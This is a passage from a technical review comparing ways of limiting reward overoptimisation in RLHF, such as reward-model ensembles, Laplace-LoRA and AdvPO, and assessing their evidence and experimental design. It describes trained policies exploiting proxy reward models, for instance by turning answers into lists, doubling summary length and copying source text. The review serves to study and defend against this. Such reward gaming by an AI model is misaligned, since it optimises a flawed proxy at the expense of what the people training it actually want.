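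Hahami and colleagues attribute the minimum's poor performance to ensembles that are too small or too correlated. The summarisation results fit the correlation explanation poorly. Taking the minimum lowered the fine-tune ensemble's result by 0.5 points and the pretrain ensemble's by 1.7, although the pretrain members were less correlated. This may be because the lowest of five scores is a noisier basis for choosing when members differ more.

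The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to convergence for each KL coefficient. The next table shows the rewards the larger T5 model gave to dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune, average | Fine-tune, minus one standard deviation | Pretrain, average | Pretrain, minus one standard deviation |
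|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.025, the fine-tune ensemble's average beats the single model by 0.39. But a single model with a coefficient of 0.1 reaches 1.43, only 0.07 below the best result for the fine-tune average. A stronger KL penalty would therefore have provided most of that ensemble's apparent gain. The pretrain ensemble still leads the single model by 0.32. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the fine-tune average also leads when each method uses its best coefficient, scoring 2.56 against 2.32 for a single model. The published table gives no spread across training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

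As a judge, PaLM 2 detected more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning policies than the larger T5 model did. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can share their mistakes and so overstate how well the policy is doing.

Ensembles can use less compute if their members share more than a pretraining seed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compared a single reward model, a full ensemble of three, and one backbone with three linear heads. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and results were averaged over three PPO seeds. Ordinary PPO overoptimised, and the paper reports that the three-headed model countered this. Because the reward scales differed, the paper compares the three-headed model with the single model and with the full ensemble in separate charts, so the three cannot be ranked directly.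 The paper also justifies using three members by citing Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three members and four.

### Laplace-LoRA on a reward model of 70 million parameters

In their 2024 test, Yang and colleagues used almost the same set-up as Coste and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters. They ranked the responses by the variance rule and by the standard deviation rule.

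The single model's gold score eventually fell as n grew, and penalising the Laplace uncertainty raised that score. Averaging an ensemble's scores also worked much better than using the single model, and giving every member its own Laplace posterior improved the result further. The variance and standard deviation rules performed about equally at moderate strengths, but performance fell more under the standard deviation rule at higher values of k, up to 30.

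These results appear as curves of normalised reward with no table of values, so the size of the gains is hard to state. No chart shows a single model with a Laplace posterior alongside an ensemble, although a builder would most like to know whether the first can replace the second. Values of k are also not comparable between the single and combined versions, because the combined variance formula divides by the number of members. With five equally uncertain members, k = 10 subtracts only as much as k = 2 does for one member.

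The paper's conclusion also claims the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the paper reports no such result. Its only reinforcement learning experiment shows a policy overoptimising an ordinary reward model.

Results from a 70-million-parameter proxy are limited evidence about large models, and most of the differences suggest the method would help less at scale. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies overoptimise less, which leaves less for a penalty to correct. The curvature approximation also becomes coarser as models grow. If the reward models used the same rank-10 compression as the team's earlier question-answering models, it kept 10 of 512 directions in a typical layer of the small Pythia model, but would keep 10 of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Samplawski and colleagues' calibration results on ARC-Challenge also worsened steadily as the base model grew.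 However, a tiny proxy makes part of the task harder, because much of its error comes from being unable to represent the gold function, and no posterior over its adapters covers that error. The experiment is good evidence that a Laplace variance can carry useful information about reward errors, but very weak evidence that the same method would work on an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

### Penalising the policy's average gain

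The largest reward model in these four studies had 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used it with a last-layer uncertainty estimate and a different kind of penalty. (This is not the group that compared three types of ensemble in January 2024.)

For a response with feature vector z, their uncertainty is

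b·√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

where the sum runs over every response in the preference data and b sets the scale. This resembles the Bayesian linear head without its weights, but the sum contains individual responses instead of differences between them. For one comparison,

z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ = ½(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + ½(z⁺ + z⁻)(z⁺ + z⁻)ᵀ.

The labels provide information only about the first term on the right. Because of the second term, M understates the uncertainty about the weight of any feature that both responses share. For example, with λ = 1 and 100 comparisons between responses with features (½, 1) and (−½, 1), the labels provide no information about the second feature's weight, so its standard deviation should stay at 1. M gives 1/√201 ≈ 0.07. The formula therefore measures how much a response resembles the training responses, which may be a helpful signal but isn't the posterior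 uncertainty about the reward.

Their policy objective, AdvPO, imagines an adversary who picks the head's weights θ from the region

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b²

to make the policy look as bad as possible. The adversary must choose one θ for all prompts. Let δ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. The policy's estimated gain over the references is θ̂ᵀδ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lowest value the adversary can reach is

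θ̂ᵀδ − b·√(δᵀM⁻¹δ).

This is the standard deviation version of the variance penalty on a policy's average gain, with M in place of H. During training, the algorithm scores each response with the adversary's weights and updates those weights as δ changes.

AdvPO penalises the average difference between the policy's responses and their references, and this penalty is never larger than the average of penalties computed for each response separately. Suppose half the responses lie 1 unit above their references in some uncertain feature and half lie 1 unit below. Separate penalties would penalise every response, although an error in that feature's weight would cancel across the whole set. AdvPO applies no penalty because the average difference is zero. If all the responses lie 1 unit above, the two methods give the same penalty, and this is the case in which the policy may be exploiting an error.

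Zhang and colleagues first used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and deliberately made 30% of the labels wrong. On both a dialogue and a summarisation dataset, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, which kept the policy close to its starting point. They ran both methods without a KL penalty to provoke the most severe overoptimisation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain KL penalty, which also keeps the policy close to its starting point, would have done as well.

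They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the finished policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summaries. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows the first-named method's win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
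| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Per-response penalty against three 3B models | 39.5 to 31.0 | 64 to 26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO against three 3B models | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
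| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84 to 16 |

On summaries, AdvPO beat the version without references by about as much as it beat ordinary PPO. The summary references were of high quality, so they probably account for much of the gain. PPO with references is the better baseline for judging the effect of the uncertainty. Excluding ties, AdvPO beat it by 71 to 50 on dialogue and by 55 to 39 on summaries. Two equally good policies would produce splits at least this uneven about 7% and 12% of the time, respectively, and about 1.4% of the time for the two datasets combined. The uncertainty seems to have helped, but less than the comparison with ordinary PPO suggests.

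The comparison with ensembles has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues matched total size, comparing one 7-billion-parameter reward model with three 3-billion-parameter models from another family. A larger reward model usually gives better scores, so AdvPO might have won even if its variance estimates were useless. They also trained three 7-billion-parameter models to track uncertainty during PPO, but did not include them in any policy comparison. The LoRA ensemble may have lost by a wide margin partly because of a problem the other Zhang group found, in which adapters performed poorly on a backbone that had not first been trained to predict rewards.

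Their way of choosing b is worth copying. They tried four values of b², from 1 to 15, and kept the one that stopped the uncertainty from rising late in training while giving the highest reward on validation prompts. In the human-preference experiments, this requires no gold model.

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper contains a rare test of an actual Gaussian process (GP) on a reward model's features, using a squared-exponential kernel and 2,000 random training points. During PPO, the GP's standard deviation rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On dialogue, it tracked the gap about as well as the last-layer formula. On summaries, it also rose between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold still agreed, so Zhang and colleagues preferred their own formula. The early rise could be appropriate, because a policy can produce text unlike the reward model's training data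 before the reward model misjudges it, and uncertainty should increase in either case. They didn't train a policy with the GP's variance, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two makes the better penalty.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tested other signals. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on typical responses to predict a reward model's hidden features. A large prediction error means the response is probably unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared error from the reward. This penalises novelty without defining a distribution over reward functions, but the experiment is close to the one needed to test the five methods.

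The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and n went up to 512. Responses were scored by whether the answer was correct, which avoids the weaknesses of a gold model. The error network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
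| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in performance and also raised the peak, so early stopping alone would not have produced the same gain. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than any combination of reward and uncertainty. That result reflects the harm done by the reward model more than any property of the penalty. A test therefore needs a baseline that uses the uncertainty alone, because if choosing the most typical response beats the penalised reward, the penalty has not made the reward useful.

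Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features. On GSM8K at n = 512, this version reached a best accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the version that predicted the reward model's features in the same set of runs. The novelty signal thus worked better when it was based on the features the reward model uses to score responses.

Other recent papers do not test whether the uncertainty limits overoptimisation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a best-of-n rule that ranks responses by a lower confidence bound on the reward. Xu and colleagues measured their SNGP-routed policies only after training, and Pan and colleagues left broader tests of policy training to later work.

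### What has been tested on what

The table lists the evidence by method. It includes only experiments that optimised a policy or selected responses and checked how true quality changed as optimisation increased. A dash means there appears to be no published test, though one may exist.

| Method | Largest reward model | Optimiser | Outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP on 2,000 points (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | PPO, tracking only | Variance rose with the reward gap; – for a penalty | Last-layer formula, ensembles |
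| Last-layer uncertainty (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion | PPO | Gold reward stayed high | PPO; in final policies also 3B and LoRA ensembles |
| SNGP head | – | – | – | – |
| Laplace-LoRA (Yang and colleagues) | 70 million | Best-of-n | Higher gold score at large n | Single model; ensemble, for the combined version |
| Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds (Coste and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | No decline with a penalty, plus a small KL term in PPO | Single model with several KL coefficients |
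| Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds (Eisenstein and colleagues) | 3 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | Less overoptimisation, not eliminated | Single model with several KL coefficients |
| Ensemble, pretraining seeds (Eisenstein and colleagues) | 3 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | Better again, shared errors remained | Single model, fine-tune ensemble |
| Ensemble, three heads (*Scalable Ensembling*) | 1.3 billion | PPO | Less overoptimisation | Single model, full ensemble |
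| Ensemble, diverse LoRA adapters (Zhai and colleagues) | Small OPT model | Reinforcement learning | No decline with a penalty | Same ensemble without a penalty |
| Epistemic network as a penalty | – | – | – | – |

The empty row for epistemic networks is surprising. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both used epistemic heads to choose comparisons, and these heads already produce a spread of rewards for every response. Adding a penalty based on that spread would take little extra code.

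### Errors that every plausible function shares

An ensemble can only detect an error if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors they agreed on by comparing the outputs of optimised policies with the training data. They used pretrain ensembles, the most varied kind, and found five changes that the ensemble failed to prevent:

- Dialogue answers turned into lists. About half had that format after training, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data.
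- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- Those news summaries also dropped most of their numbers.

A simple example shows why more members don't help. Suppose true quality varies across responses with variance 1, and each member's score has an independent error with variance 1 and an error shared by all members, also with variance 1. By the shrinkage formula from the discussion of Gaussian noise, a single model's score should shrink to 1/(1 + 2) = 33% of its value. Averaging five members raises this to 1/(1 + 1.2) = 45%, and averaging infinitely many raises it to only 50%. The shared error makes up half of the error variance with one member, 83% with five, and all of it in the limit.

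A penalty can redirect the policy towards errors that the ensemble members share. Suppose two kinds of bad response are both overrated by 2 on average, but the members' scores have a variance of 2 for the first kind and 0.01 for the second. Subtracting the variance from the mean reward removes the first kind's advantage but leaves the second overrated by 1.99, so the policy learns to produce the second.

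A better posterior should detect some of these errors. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but far shorter than those the policy eventually wrote. The labels don't show whether longer summaries are still preferred at twice the length, so plausible reward functions should differ there. But the ensemble members extrapolated alike. A linear head with a Gaussian posterior does little better, because its mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data, citing, among other works, a 2005 paper on preference learning with Gaussian processes. Whether such a method would assign high uncertainty to the long summaries depends on how strongly the backbone's features reflect length.

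The lists are harder to explain. They were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did not generally favour them. The members may have rewarded a quality that lists tend to have, such as an appearance of thoroughness. Policies trained against only three of the five members adopted lists about half the time, so the members did not respond identically. Eisenstein and colleagues ran this analysis with the members' average score, so it does not show whether subtracting the spread of their scores would have reduced the lists.

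No posterior can capture some other shared errors. If annotators overrate confident answers, more labels concentrate the posterior on reward functions that overrate them too. The reward model has then accurately learned incorrect labels, and a simulation with a gold model can't reveal this problem.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would build every method from the same trained reward model with several billion parameters, the same set of preference comparisons and the same policy. The ensemble needs extra training runs, so the other methods should get an equal computing budget, which could go towards a larger backbone, for example. The compute used at scoring time matters too. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, generating and scoring a token takes about 2.7 billion multiply-adds with one reward model and 7.9 billion with five.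 A single model could therefore rank nearly three times as many candidates with the same compute as the five-model ensemble, although a model that is already overoptimising might gain nothing from the extra candidates.

Every ensemble result also needs to be compared with the plain average of the same members. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. include this comparison, and it changes how their results look.

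One control is to shuffle the error bars among the candidates for each prompt and apply the same penalty. Shuffled error bars contain no information about which response is uncertain, but they add noise to the ranking and so make the selection less extreme. Once optimisation has passed the point where the gold score peaks, a less extreme selection raises the gold score, so some of the benefit of a real penalty could come from this effect alone. The difference in gold score between the real and shuffled penalties measures what the uncertainty estimates contribute.

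The plain baseline should have its own sweep of KL coefficients, or of n in best-of-n, and each method should be compared at its best setting. In the dialogue results with small reward models, comparing at a single weak coefficient turned a difference of 0.07 into one of 0.39. The best setting has to be chosen using something that a real builder would have. One option is to give every method, including the baseline, the same few hundred human comparisons for choosing its coefficients, and to keep the gold model for the final measurement on different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' rule of watching for the uncertainty to level off works for the penalised methods but can't be used to choose a KL coefficient for an ordinary reward model.

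The results should include the whole curve. The peak score shows whether a method found better responses, whereas the final score can be higher only because the method avoided a decline that early stopping would also have avoided. Coste and colleagues repeated only the policy training for their main PPO curves, which leaves out the variation between reward models. Their five single models behaved so differently that it seems necessary to test several independently trained ensembles and several Laplace fits from different seeds.

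The final policies then need to be evaluated by people, or at least by a model that was not trained on the same preferences. Length, list formatting, copied text and missing numbers are also easy to count, and these counts would have exposed all five changes that Eisenstein and colleagues found, including those on which every reward model agreed.
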